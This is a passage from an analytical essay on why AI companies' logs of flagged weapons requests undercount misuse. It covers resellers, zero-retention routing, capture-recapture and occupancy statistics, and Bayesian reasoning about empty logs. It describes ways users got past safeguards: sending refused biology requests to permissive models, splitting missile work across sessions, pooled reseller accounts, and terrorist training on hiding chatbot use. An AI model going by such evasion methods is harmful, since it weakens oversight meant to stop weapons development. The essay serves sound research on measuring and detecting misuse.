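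Other developers publish less. Z.ai released no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web, and the model refused none of the dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI gave it. Governments have tested some open-weight models themselves, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concentrated on cyber.

### Two resellers in Anthropic's report

The chikungunya platform and the orthopoxvirus grant application, both described earlier, reached Claude through resellers. They hid different things from Anthropic.

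The chikungunya platform normally sent its users' requests through a zero data retention service, so Anthropic could not go back and read them. Anthropic found that the blocked grant application that started the investigation would normally have gone through the same service. This suggests the application reached the company through an exception to the platform's usual practice.

Anthropic could see more of the platform's developers than of its users because the developers worked with Claude through accounts outside the zero-retention service. It learned that they thought of academic researchers as customers, that Claude's refusals bothered those customers, and that the platform sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. After Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, the developers changed the service to send biology questions to more permissive models,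 and the scientists kept reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention.

This is a problem for anyone who counts flagged requests, because the questions most likely to set off Anthropic's detector went to a competitor, while milder parts of the same project, such as editing, stayed with Claude. If the platform had sorted the requests perfectly, Anthropic would have counted no weapons-related requests from dozens of life scientists, and that count would have been accurate for its own service. The competitor might have had a record of the sensitive questions, but not of the surrounding work that made them worrying.

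In the orthopoxvirus case, Anthropic could read the conversation and saw the whole application, including the laboratory's access to high-containment facilities and its plans to work with live viruses, but the reseller hid who was asking. The shared account's history mixed different people's work and left out anything the same scientist had asked through other resellers. Methods that look for repeated alarms from one account don't work well here, because a dozen customers sharing an account, with one alarm each, look like one very suspicious person, and a customer who buys from several resellers can look like several people with one alarm each.

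Because of pooled accounts, a log can also include requests from people who never meant to send them there. Anthropic found that Moonshot was secretly forwarding some of its customers' requests to Claude and showing them Claude's answers. It forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. One of these customers, probably linked to the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a particular individual. The customer had chosen a Chinese provider and had no reason to think an American company could read the request. Anthropic rarely sees what people ask other companies' chatbots, and it saw this request by accident.

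### Why the missing attackers are different

Attackers probably don't avoid logged services at random, because the qualities that make an attacker dangerous also make it easier to avoid those services. A company therefore probably can't correct its count by dividing by the share of attackers it sees, or treat those attackers as a fair sample of the rest.

A skilled person can set up a local model, judge whether its answers are right, and do without a chatbot when the answers are bad. Someone with money can pay for computers, resellers and colleagues. Someone who has thought seriously about getting caught is more likely to have thought seriously about the rest of the plan. A gifted chemist can be careless, but it seems clear that capable attackers are generally less likely to appear in the logs.

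In the invented example below, 180 untrained people and 20 trained ones are pursuing a weapon. The company recognises every one of them who uses a logged channel.

| | Untrained | Trained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuing a weapon | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| On a logged channel | 162 (90%) | 4 (20%) | 166 |
| On a logged channel after safeguards tighten | 144 (80%) | 1 (5%) | 145 |

Trained people are 10% of the attackers but only 2.4% of the attackers the company sees. After it tightens its safeguards, some users go elsewhere, so the number of attackers it sees falls by 13% and the share who are trained falls to 0.7%. Nobody in the example gave up, but the company could easily conclude that it had deterred some attackers and that those who remained were mostly harmless.

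Strong safeguards can still be worth having when they drive people away, because someone who moves to a weaker model gets less help, and some people probably give up. The bird flu researcher moved only as far as Claude's weakest models, where Anthropic could still read the messages. But an analyst can't tell from a falling count at one company whether people gave up or went elsewhere. Finding those who moved to another provider would require that provider's records, and there would be no such records for those who moved to a local model.

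### Whether attackers would choose the best model

One could reasonably reply that attackers tend to use logged services because those services have the best models and are convenient. Some evidence supports this. Hundreds of people asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons from accounts that OpenAI could close. The scientists in Anthropic's cases went to considerable trouble to use Claude from places where the company doesn't offer it, even though they could have used capable open-weight models.

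A weapons cell in Yemen is an even better example. Its members used Claude in place of human software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. When a field test apparently failed, they returned to Claude within hours to find out why. They had strong reasons for secrecy but still used a service whose provider could read their messages, so c is unlikely to be close to zero even for serious actors.

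However, these examples all come from companies' own investigations, which could find only people who had used a logged service. They show that some attackers use such services, but not how many don't. The Yemeni cell had also built an offline simulation toolkit that didn't depend on Claude, so some of its work could have continued unseen after the ban.

A person with a dangerous question might get more from a model that is several months behind and refuses nothing than from the best model. Claude Fable 5 refused nearly all of one testing company's biology questions, and SaferAI couldn't finish its cyber test on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently. The person also needs only a model good enough for the step they are stuck on, and if their plan takes a year or two, they can wait for one.

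Convenience is also a weaker reason to use hosted models than it was when Narayanan and Kapoor expected most people to prefer them. Meta has compressed Muse Glimmer's language model to under 20 gigabytes and reports that it runs at conversational speed on a recent MacBook. Large open-weight models still need much more powerful machines, but hosting companies rent access to them cheaply. AISI estimated that one long cyber test cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

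The reply is most convincing when applied to untrained people acting on impulse, who are the subject of *When an empty log is evidence*. It is much less convincing when applied to someone trained and patient who has reason to worry about the police.

### Estimating the number nobody sees

Ecologists estimate the number of fish they can't see by catching some, marking and releasing them, and later catching another batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch is roughly the share of the whole population they caught the first time. Epidemiologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many patients are missing from two overlapping registers.

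AI companies could do something similar with banned users. Suppose one provider bans 40 people in a year for seeking help with weapons, another bans 30, and six people are on both lists. The first provider caught six of the second provider's 30, or 20%. If it also caught 20% of everyone else, its 40 people are a fifth of the total:

estimated total = 40 × 30 / 6 = 200

The two lists contain 64 different people, so about 136 of the estimated 200 would be on neither. Only six people are on both lists, so chance alone gives the estimate a wide margin of error. The 95% interval for the 20% overlap runs from about 8% to 39%, which puts the total between roughly 100 and 520.

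A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes everyone is equally easy to catch, or at least that people caught by one provider are no more likely than others to be caught by the second. Suppose there are actually 500 people. Twenty are conspicuous, and each provider independently catches half of them. The other 480 are discreet, and the first provider catches 30 and the second catches 20. The lists again contain 40 and 30 people. The expected overlap is five conspicuous people and about one discreet person, so the formula again gives about 200, less than half the true number. Conspicuous people are more likely to appear on both lists, which makes the lists seem more complete than they are.

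Cooperation between companies pushes the estimate in the same direction. Anthropic shares its findings with other AI companies, as it should. But if one company bans someone because another warned it, the overlap no longer measures how well either company finds people by itself. The statisticians would need to know which companies found each person independently.

Other errors make the estimate too high. People who return under new identities are hard to match, and if the companies recognised only four of the six shared cases, the formula would give 300. The estimate is also too high if attackers stay with one provider, because the lists then overlap less than they would by chance. Analysts could correct for the largest of these errors if they knew which it was, but most of the errors depend on the behaviour of people nobody has found.

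With three or more lists, statisticians can test for some of these patterns and adjust for them. But no number of provider lists can account for people who use only a local model, or no model, because they have no chance of appearing on any list. Adding 1,000 of them to the example would not change the 40, the 30 or the six, so the estimate would still be 200. That estimate covers only the people the two companies could in principle have caught, which is a smaller group than the people pursuing a weapon.

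A list of suspects from outside the industry would help more. Suppose the police used informants, purchases and tips to investigate 25 people for planning such attacks, and the chatbot companies had independently flagged two of them. That would suggest that the companies catch about 8% of such people, with a 95% interval from 1% to 26%. This figure is a direct estimate of the product of the five shares in the first section's formula, including u and c, which no company can find in its own records. Police tend to catch careless people, so the true figure could be lower. Collecting 25 such cases would take years in most countries, and matching them to chatbot accounts would raise legal and privacy problems, but even a rough figure would be more useful than a more precise count of flagged conversations.

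## Requests that look ordinary one at a time

A company can have someone read a request and still leave it out of its count of weapons cases, because a person working on a weapon may type the same words as a person working on a vaccine. Many dangerous substances also have medical or scientific uses. Several countries pursued botulinum toxin as a weapon, and doctors inject tiny amounts of it, as botox, to treat migraines and muscle spasms. In the 1950s and 60s, the CIA stockpiled saxitoxin, a poison found in shellfish, for suicide and assassination, and scientists use it to study how nerves send signals. Anthropic gives these examples in its September 2026 report to explain why it often can't tell harmful biological work from useful work.

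### One question from 10,000 people

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 people ask a chatbot the same question about a toxin in a year and one of them wants a weapon. Based on the question alone, each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being that person. The company can count all 10,000 as weapons cases or none of them, and either count would be wrong.

Better software would not reliably identify these requests, because their text doesn't show whether they are part of a weapons project. A careful human reader would have the same problem. Other classifier errors are easier to catch. For example, anyone who reads a flagged conversation about Dungeons & Dragons can see that the classifier made a mistake.

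Facts about the person asking can help identify a weapons project. If work at a military laboratory is 20 times as common among weapons projects as among ordinary research, a question from such a laboratory raises the chance of a weapons project from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 500. A second fact that is equally telling, and unrelated to the first, raises it to about 1 in 26. A third such fact raises it to about 44%, so the company would still be wrong about more than half of the people it picked out using all three.

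Clues are often related, which makes them weaker evidence than they seem. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in some countries, so anyone who uses it there, including a student who wants help with homework, has to disguise their location. Living in one of those countries can explain both a foreign server and an anonymous email address, so the two may not be separate clues.

### Message, conversation, account and project

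How much context a reviewer has depends on what they are judging.

| What the reviewer judges | What it includes | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | One request and its answer | An openly harmful request | The purpose of a routine question |
| Conversation | Every message in one chat | Questions that build towards a goal | Work that continues in another chat |
| Account | Every chat under one login, over weeks or months | A long piece of work, its customers and its paperwork | Colleagues' accounts, and who is typing if several people share the login |
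| Project | Everything that people do towards one aim, on any account or service, or offline | The aim itself | Little, but a chatbot company rarely sees all of it |

A company may identify misuse by account but report it by message. For example, it could decide that an account belongs to a weapons project and then publish the number of messages from that account, most of which would look harmless by themselves.

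In an example from Anthropic, a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. Each click looks the same in both cases, so a reviewer may need to look at many requests together to tell them apart.

A fraud case in the September 2026 report shows the same thing on a large scale. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Claude handled about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The studio's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-play service, and according to Anthropic, nobody could tell from within an exchange that the customers thought they were talking to real people.

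### Missile software and purchase orders

Most steps in a large project are routine, whether or not anyone is hiding something. The Yemeni weapons cell was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glider. Its members ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Part of the work was adapting an open-source autopilot, which drone hobbyists also do.

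The members concealed what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions, so that no single session revealed the full purpose. Anthropic's safeguards still blocked many of their requests, but a count of blocked messages would have included only part of the cell's work and would not have shown that the parts belonged to three missile programmes. Anthropic says that even its investigators had a limited view of the overall effort.

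A person in Russia, who described themselves as a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, used Claude to find suppliers, ask for quotes and draft tender documents. The goods included magnetic sensors, solar wafers for spacecraft and oxygen systems for aircrew. Anthropic describes the requests as seeming "individually mundane". But the same person also had Claude help write briefings for their director, which described the arrangements as a way to evade European trade controls. A reviewer who saw only one quote request would have taken it for ordinary purchasing, and would have needed to read the rest of the account to see the buyer, the route and the reason for it.

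Even a whole account can look ordinary. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a small Russian team that was building software for a swarm of attack drones. Eight of the accounts contained only ordinary freelance work. The case could therefore be counted as one account, nine accounts or one project.

None of these cases involved weapons of mass destruction. A guided rocket has few peaceful uses, so its purpose becomes fairly clear once someone has enough of the pieces, but a whole biology project may still plausibly be meant for either peaceful use or a weapon.

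### Influenza, venoms and toxins

The bird flu researcher used Claude to go through the scientific literature, design studies, analyse data and edit text. Each of these tasks is normal for a scientist trying to recognise dangerous strains early. Taken together, the account's thousands of messages set out early plans for experiments that could produce a virus with more potential to cause a pandemic, and the data suggested that the research group had physical samples. Even the whole account left the reason for the experiments uncertain, because early warning and weapons development could both involve the same plan.

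The stated aim in the venom case was medical, but Anthropic was concerned partly because the researcher's collection also included toxins that cause paralysis and because the work belonged to a state-supported programme. The company also relied on international assessments that had raised concerns about this class of toxins in that country. Those assessments were not in any chat, so a reviewer who had only the full log would have had less reason to worry.

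The researcher had also cited articles on the dual-use nature of protein design. Anthropic reasonably treats this as a sign that the researcher knew the risks, but responsible scientists cite such articles too.

The toxin researcher also described the work mostly in terms of treatments. Anthropic learned more from the quarterly progress reports the researcher wrote with Claude, which described state priority research under a national programme. The researcher's request to keep some descriptions vague is suspicious in that setting, though scientists sometimes have ordinary reasons to be vague about unpublished work.

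Paperwork was the most revealing material in several of these cases. The procurement manager explained the scheme to a director, the toxin researcher reported to a funder, and the chikungunya investigation began with a grant application. People have to explain their purpose to whoever pays for the work, but rarely to a chatbot. If the toxin researcher had written the progress reports without Claude, Anthropic would have seen the technical questions but known much less about the programme behind them.

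### Does open malice mean a lack of skill?

Anthropic claims that openly stated malice is often a sign of an unsophisticated actor, because capable people know companies are watching and can present their work as ordinary research. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at the company, told the *New York Times* that users don't announce a plan to kill everybody "in a comic book kind of way" (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*).

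Some people may have nothing to hide because they don't know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of the Soviet programme Biopreparat, where most researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive science. Ken Alibek, a senior official who defected to the United States in 1992, described scientists who learned the programme's real purpose only after promotion into an inner circle.

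Suppose a programme like that had 5,000 scientists who used a chatbot, and only 100 of them knew its purpose. The other 4,900 would ask their questions honestly, with no interest in weapons. There would be at most 100 people with harmful intent, but 5,000 contributing to a weapon, all in one programme. The argument from scarce requests depends on people knowing that they are working on a weapon.

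The claim about open malice is plausible, but Anthropic supports it with reasoning and selected examples rather than a measured comparison of skilled and unskilled users. Some of its own cases suggest the opposite. The procurement manager wrote plainly about evading trade controls. The Russian drone team had the technical skill to test its code on real hardware, and its software included "person" as a target type. Capable people can be careless, or may assume that nobody is reading their messages.

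Someone who states no harmful aim isn't necessarily sophisticated, since nearly everyone who asks an ordinary question is doing ordinary work. If analysts treated openly harmful requests as harmless because the people making them are unskilled, and ordinary requests as dangerous because the people making them are skilled, no log could count as evidence of low risk. A low count of openly harmful requests is evidence that few careless people are asking, but it is much weaker evidence about careful people.

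### Counts that are too high

The same ambiguity can inflate a count. Klein told the *Times* that Anthropic doesn't know whether the chikungunya research was meant for a weapon. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report before publication, called the findings "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models, according to Volz. Weber would presumably count all five biological cases as weapons work, although Anthropic doesn't claim harmful intent in any of them. The count would be 35 if it included the whole 30-day sweep, which press accounts such as Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* treated as concerning.

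Weber and a sceptic could agree on every fact in the log and still disagree about what it shows. Suppose the evidence is 20 times as likely to come from a weapons project as from ordinary research. An analyst who began with a 1% suspicion of the institution would end at about 17%, while one who began at 30%, because of what they know about that country's military, would end at about 90%. Reading more messages of the same kind might not settle the disagreement, because it comes entirely from what the analysts believed beforehand. Inspectors, defectors or intelligence about the institution could settle it.

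Anthropic erred on the side of caution and banned the accounts. That is a sensible rule for deciding whom to serve, because a mistaken ban does far less harm than helping with a weapon. But it inflates estimates, based on those bans, of how many people are working on weapons.

### Linking requests, and the cost

Companies can respond by examining requests together. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that checking each interaction separately and then discarding it is not enough, because the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) makes the same argument and mentions threats disguised as routine research.

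A provider can link separate requests only if it stores them. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping business customers' messages to that model for at least 30 days, even for customers who previously had zero data retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that staff can't read the messages by default, that a small group of approved reviewers may open flagged ones, and that a tamper-proof log records each access. Many companies still objected, especially in regulated industries such as banking and healthcare. Microsoft was among those that restricted internal use of the model, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

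Anthropic relaxed the rule within three months. The 30-day minimum remains the default, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, but eligible customers can temporarily use the models without retention for internal applications. Anthropic is also introducing a system that lets customers keep the stored messages in their own cloud accounts. Automated software looks for patterns over time and sends alerts to the customer, whose staff review them. OpenAI plans a similar system, in which it would learn the type and severity of a problem but could not read the messages unless the customer shared them.

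These arrangements protect privacy and probably catch more than checking one message at a time. However, OpenAI could count alerts but would need a customer's help to confirm that any alert was a true case. A bank has good reason to investigate an employee who misuses an account, but if the organisation itself is running a weapons project, the reviewer may be a colleague of the person who set off the alert. The banks and hospitals that asked for these systems are unlikely places for such a project, so this weakness may not matter much at present.

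Storage periods also limit which requests anyone can link. Thirty days of messages cover only part of a six-month project. Anthropic keeps flagged material for longer, but the early steps may look ordinary and never set off a flag, so the company could have deleted them by the time a later step made them look important.

Linking can also harm innocent people. If 50 chemists at a drug company share a login, their combined questions may look like one person's worrying project. If a company bans every linked account, as Anthropic did with the Russian drone team, a mistaken link would cut off people who had done nothing wrong. Where linking fails, a company may block more requests instead, and Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) find in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that stronger protection then means blocking more innocent users. Anthropic estimates that its cyber, biology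 and chemistry safeguards pass queries to a weaker model in under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. A rate of 4% would affect 40,000 sessions in every million, presumably almost all of them harmless.

### But investigators found these cases

A fair objection is that all of these cases are public because Anthropic found them. Investigators identified all three users even though the procurement manager's requests looked mundane and most of the venom and toxin work got past the classifier. A company that examines whole accounts may therefore detect misuse even when each request looks ordinary.

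This is a good reason to think that v, the share of recognisable attackers in the first section's formula, is well above zero for a company with skilled investigators. We can't tell from these cases how far above zero it is, because nobody knows how many similar projects the investigators missed.

The users in the biological cases were also easier to find and ban because all of them had evaded Anthropic's restrictions on where people can use Claude. A scientist doing the same work in a country where Claude is available would not need to hide their location, so investigators would have one less reason to look. Anthropic also could not ban that scientist under the regional rules it used against the venom and toxin accounts.

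Investigations also take time, so any count omits projects still under way. Anthropic banned the Yemeni cell after it had already test-fired a rocket. If four such projects started each month and each took three months to become recognisable, the log would contain about 12 unrecognised projects at any moment, even if investigators eventually found every one.

A company could test its investigators by planting harmless imitations of whole weapons projects, each spread over several weeks and accounts. If the investigators found eight of 20, their success rate would be about 40%, with a 95% interval from 19% to 64%. Five confirmed real cases would then suggest about 12 in total, or between four and 29 after allowing for chance in the count of five but not for uncertainty in the success rate. The test would help little with a programme like Biopreparat, because investigators could read everything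 that most of its scientists wrote and find only sincere research.

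## When an empty log is evidence

If a company searches its chatbot logs for weapons requests and finds none, it has some evidence about how many people want such weapons. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find a request if someone had been making one. That chance may be high for careless people on a well-monitored service and close to zero for a trained group, so an analyst has to consider the two separately.

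### Bayes' rule and the missing request

According to a popular saying, absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Taken literally, this is wrong. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a short proof in a passage that Econlib, an economics website, quotes with approval. Let H be the hypothesis that someone is pursuing a weapon and E the event that the company sees a request. Then

P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E)

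The probability of H before checking the log is a weighted average of its probability if the log contains a request and its probability if it doesn't, so it lies between the two. If finding a request would raise the probability, finding none must lower it. Yudkowsky adds that the drop may be large or tiny, depending on how reliably the cause produces the sign. Fossils form so rarely that a missing fossil is very weak evidence that an animal never existed.

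In *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence*, Elliott Sober (2009) reads the saying more charitably, to mean that absence of evidence is usually not *much* evidence of absence. He measures the strength of evidence by a likelihood ratio, the probability of the observation if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival is true. For example, if every fish in a net is longer than ten inches, that is evidence about the fish in the lake only if the net could have held shorter ones. If its holes are ten inches wide, every fish caught would be longer than that even if the lake were full of smaller fish.

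For an empty log, suppose first that nobody is pursuing a weapon. The company then finds nothing, leaving false alarms aside. If someone is pursuing one, the company finds nothing with probability 1 − s, where s is the probability that it would have confirmed at least one case. (This s covers all five steps in the first section's formula, not only the sensitivity of the software.) Bayes' rule then gives

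odds after silence = odds before × (1 − s)

Suppose an analyst starts with a 10% probability that someone is pursuing a weapon, or odds of 1 to 9. If s is 0.9, an empty log divides the odds by ten, and the probability falls to about 1%. If s is 0.05, it falls only to about 9.5%. The table gives the results for other starting probabilities.

| Chance that the company would have seen the threat (s) | Starting from 1% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
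|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95% | 9.5% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 5.3% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 9% |
| 0.99 | 0.01% | 0.11% | 1% |

False alarms don't change these figures if they are equally likely with and without an attacker, because they make an empty log less probable by the same factor in both cases.

### How well an analyst must know s

For a single attacker, s is the product of the five shares u, c, v, d and r. The shares have to average about 0.98 for s to reach 0.9, and 0.87 even for s to reach 0.5. An analyst who wants to divide the odds by ten because of an empty log therefore has to be confident that almost nobody drops out at any step, including the two that the log can't measure.

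If s is small, its exact value hardly matters. An empty log lowers the probability from 10% to 9.9% if s is 0.01, and to 9.1% if s is 0.1.

Analysts who are unsure about s should use its average. If s is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.05, the average is 0.475, and an empty log lowers the probability of an attacker from 10% to about 5.5%. If there is an attacker despite the empty log, the probability that s is 0.05 rises from 50% to about 90%, because the company would probably have caught the attacker if s were 0.9.

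An empty log is much better evidence against many attackers than against one. In the second invented scenario of the first section, each attacker had a 1.8% chance of becoming a confirmed case. If 200 such attackers acted independently, the company would have a 97% chance of seeing at least one, so an empty log would lower a 10% belief that they exist to about 0.3%. With six attackers, that chance is only about 10%, and the belief falls only to 9%. However, 200 members of one organisation are not independent. If they all follow the same instructions about which tools to use, the company may see none of them.

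### How ecologists decide that a species is absent

Ecologists often have to decide whether an animal that nobody saw was really absent. *Estimating site occupancy rates when detection probabilities are less than one* (MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues, 2002) proposes visiting each site several times and using the pattern of sightings to estimate how often observers miss the species.

Let ψ be the probability that a species lives at a site, and p the probability that one visit detects it if it does. Write 1 for a visit that detects the species and 0 for one that does not. A site with the history 01010 must be occupied, and the probability of that history is

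ψ × (1 − p) × p × (1 − p) × p × (1 − p)

A site with the history 00000 is either occupied and missed five times or empty:

ψ × (1 − p)^5 + (1 − ψ)

Multiplying the probabilities for all the sites gives the probability of the whole survey's results, and a computer finds the values of ψ and p that make it highest. The sites with mixed histories show how often a visit to an occupied site detects nothing, which makes it possible to estimate how many of the sites with no detections are occupied.

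MacKenzie and colleagues tried the method on volunteers' records of frog and toad calls at wetlands in Maryland. Volunteers visited each site about nine times on average, though some only twice, and heard American toads at 10 of 29 sites, or 34%. The estimated share of sites with toads was about 49%, with a standard error of about 13 percentage points. For spring peepers, which are small, loud frogs, the estimate was 85% against an observed 83%, so volunteers had missed hardly any sites.

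The second formula above leads back to Bayes' rule. If half of all ponds have toads and a visit detects them 30% of the time, five visits without a detection give an s of 0.83 and leave a 14% chance that toads are there. If a visit detects them only 5% of the time, the chance is still 44%. MacKenzie and colleagues advise caution when detection is below 15% and there are fewer than seven visits, because the model then has difficulty distinguishing an empty site from one where observers missed the animal, and its estimates sometimes put the species at nearly every site.

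### What carries over to chatbot logs

A company could use the method on its own stored conversations by giving the same month of records to several detectors or review teams that work separately, and treating each search as a visit. Stored text suits the method better than toads do, since it doesn't move or fall silent between searches. This would estimate how often the company overlooks a request that is in its records.

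Repeated searches would not help with requests that no search can recognise. Imagine 100 ponds, 40 of them with toads. At 20 of those the toads call often, and at the other 20 they never call. After ten visits, volunteers would have heard toads at nearly all of the first 20, usually several times. A statistical model fitted to those records would give a high detection rate and an estimate of about 20 occupied ponds. More visits would narrow the margin of error, but the estimate would still be half the true number. Searches of chatbot logs would likewise miss an attacker whose questions look like ordinary coursework, and the logs hold nothing from a person who never uses the service.

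MacKenzie and colleagues also assume that nobody records a species where it is absent. *Improving occupancy estimation when two types of observational error occur* (Miller et al., 2011) drops that assumption. Dropping it matters even more for chatbot logs, where most flags are false. A third assumption is that sites don't gain or lose the species during the survey. *Applied Raptor Ecology* describes how this assumption can fail for birds of prey. If a nest fails and the adults leave or become less conspicuous, later visits are less likely to detect them, and the model can overestimate how many sites were occupied. A user who leaves after a refusal or a ban would cause the same problem in a month-by-month survey of accounts. *Estimating site occupancy, colonization, and local extinction* offers a model for sites whose occupancy changes, but it still needs a detection probability above zero.

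Animals also rarely know that anyone is counting them. A toad may go quiet when a volunteer steps too close, but it doesn't learn how the survey works and move to another pond to avoid it. People planning attacks can read news about account bans, and some are taught how to avoid attention. For chatbot logs, the detection probability therefore depends partly on what attackers believe about it. Planted test conversations measure the company's part of s, but not the effect of attackers' beliefs.

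### People who ask openly

Several recent attackers asked ordinary chatbots plain questions. An active-duty US Army special forces soldier blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025, injuring seven people. He had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, ammunition and fireworks law, according to Futurism's *Cybertruck Bomber Used ChatGPT to Plan His Attack*. Police found the queries after his death. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* describes a 16-year-old in Finland who used a chatbot for months to refine a manifesto and a plan, then stabbed three female classmates in May 2025.

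The fullest record concerns the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, which killed two people and injured six. Mother Jones' *Inside a mass shooter's harrowing history with ChatGPT* (2026) reports from the logs that the man charged, who has pleaded not guilty, had sent ChatGPT more than 6,600 messages in the previous year. Dozens of conversations showed that he was lonely, suicidal and preoccupied with extremist violence. On the morning of the attack, he asked 19 questions about firearms and mass shootings in less than three hours, which was about 0.3% of his messages. He sent the last message about three minutes before the shooting began. Even a perfect detector that looked only for attack planning would have left the company and the police very little time.

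In June 2025, OpenAI closed an 18-year-old's account over scenarios involving gun violence. Some employees wanted to alert the authorities, but the company decided that the messages did not show "credible and imminent planning". In February 2026, she killed eight people at her home and a school in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI found her second account only after the attack. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) found that between those dates she had discussed guns, homemade explosives and suicide with ChatGPT, along with fantasies about mass shootings written as stories. Such conversations were easy to interpret after the attack, but a reviewer in June 2025 had to tell them apart from the violent stories that many other people write.

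Tumbler Ridge appears to be the only one of these four cases in which the company has acknowledged acting against the user before the attack. One out of four would suggest an s of 25%, but the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 81%, and four prominent cases are not a random sample. Longer lists that include only attackers who used AI can't show what share of all attackers use a chatbot. For example, the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism has identified 30 cases of AI assistance to terrorism, with more than 70 deaths, according to The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026). They include a car bombing in Delhi in November 2025, for which a member of the group behind it had researched explosives with ChatGPT and YouTube.

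The cases do show that people with strong reasons for secrecy sometimes confide in a chatbot, which makes a fairly high s plausible for untrained people acting alone. Even a moderate s can make an absence of confirmed cases informative. If 20 such people are active and each has a 30% chance of becoming a confirmed case, a company would see at least one of them more than 99.9% of the time, so finding none would be strong evidence that there were not 20. Finding none would be weaker but still useful evidence against there being five, since the company would miss all five 17% of the time.

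There is also some evidence that the system can detect people like this. HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry* reports that OpenAI told the Southport Inquiry, a British public inquiry into the murder of three girls in 2024, that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in one quarter over credible and imminent attack planning. A company that finds hundreds of people planning violence would probably also notice some who openly asked how to kill thousands. The referrals serve as a positive control, like a laboratory sample known to contain a substance, which shows whether a test can detect it. The control is imperfect, because questions about pathogens look different from questions about guns, and nobody outside the company knows how many planners it missed.

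None of the attackers described here used a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon. Someone who asks freely about a shotgun might hesitate to ask about a nerve agent, although the people who asked ChatGPT about ricin evidently weren't deterred.

### Trained and state-backed groups

The researcher Dr Juelich conducted nearly 60 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram in Nigeria. According to NDTV's *How Terrorist Groups Are Using AI To Plan Attacks And Make Bombs*, they told her that the group held training sessions on using chatbots, reportedly led by people linked to Islamic State, which included how to hide online activity. Such training lowers s for the whole group at once. Juelich thinks outsiders had significantly underestimated terrorists' use of AI.

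In The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, one source describes a group's use of AI as still conventional, but some former members said the group had previously considered mass-casualty weapons. Even an analyst with every message the group sent to chatbots might find questions about vehicles and explosives but nothing about mass-casualty weapons.

Other researchers are less alarmed. Wells (2025), in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, examines why violent extremists have been relatively slow to adopt generative AI. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* finds limited evidence that the technology significantly improves their operational capability. Both papers are reassuring about AI's present role, and neither depends on companies' logs. But slow adoption also makes empty logs less informative about how many people are pursuing a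 weapon. If most extremists have not taken up chatbots, we'd expect them to be absent from the logs, however many of them there are.

State-backed groups are sometimes detected. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes an espionage operation that used Claude against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic considers the operation consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group linked to Russia. So s is above zero even for a skilled intelligence service, at least for hacking. But hacking victims find malicious software on their computers and report it to security companies, and Microsoft published its own report on one of the methods this group used. Someone growing a virus in a closed laboratory leaves much less for outsiders to find, so investigators would have fewer leads to follow up in the log.

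Anthropic also says that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind it, because AI lets individuals run campaigns that used to need skilled teams. That makes it harder to sort logged users into trained and untrained. It is more useful to separate people by whether they would ask a chatbot openly. The Las Vegas bomber had years of military training and still typed his questions into ChatGPT.

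Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that an open asker is pursuing a weapon and, independently, a 10% chance that a secretive trained group is. The combined chance of at least one is 19%. A year then passes with no confirmed cases. If s, the chance that the detector would have confirmed a real case, is 0.9 for the open asker and 0.05 for the group, the separate probabilities fall to 1.1% and 9.5%, and the combined chance falls to 10.5%. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the trained group. An analyst who tested the detector only on open requests and applied 0.9 to both would put the combined chance at about 2%.

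### Safeguards that put people off

Plainly asking a chatbot how to make a bomb can get a user's account permanently blocked, as the German broadcaster DW points out. Some people who would otherwise ask presumably know this and don't.

Suppose that 100 users of one service would ask for help with a weapon if nobody were watching, but fear of a ban stops 80 of them from asking. The company sees 20 requests. Another company has only 20 such users, and its safeguards deter none of them, so it also sees 20 requests. If both companies dropped their safeguards, the first would receive 100 requests and the second would still receive 20. The first company's count is low because of its safeguards, so relaxing them on the basis of that count would cause it to rise.

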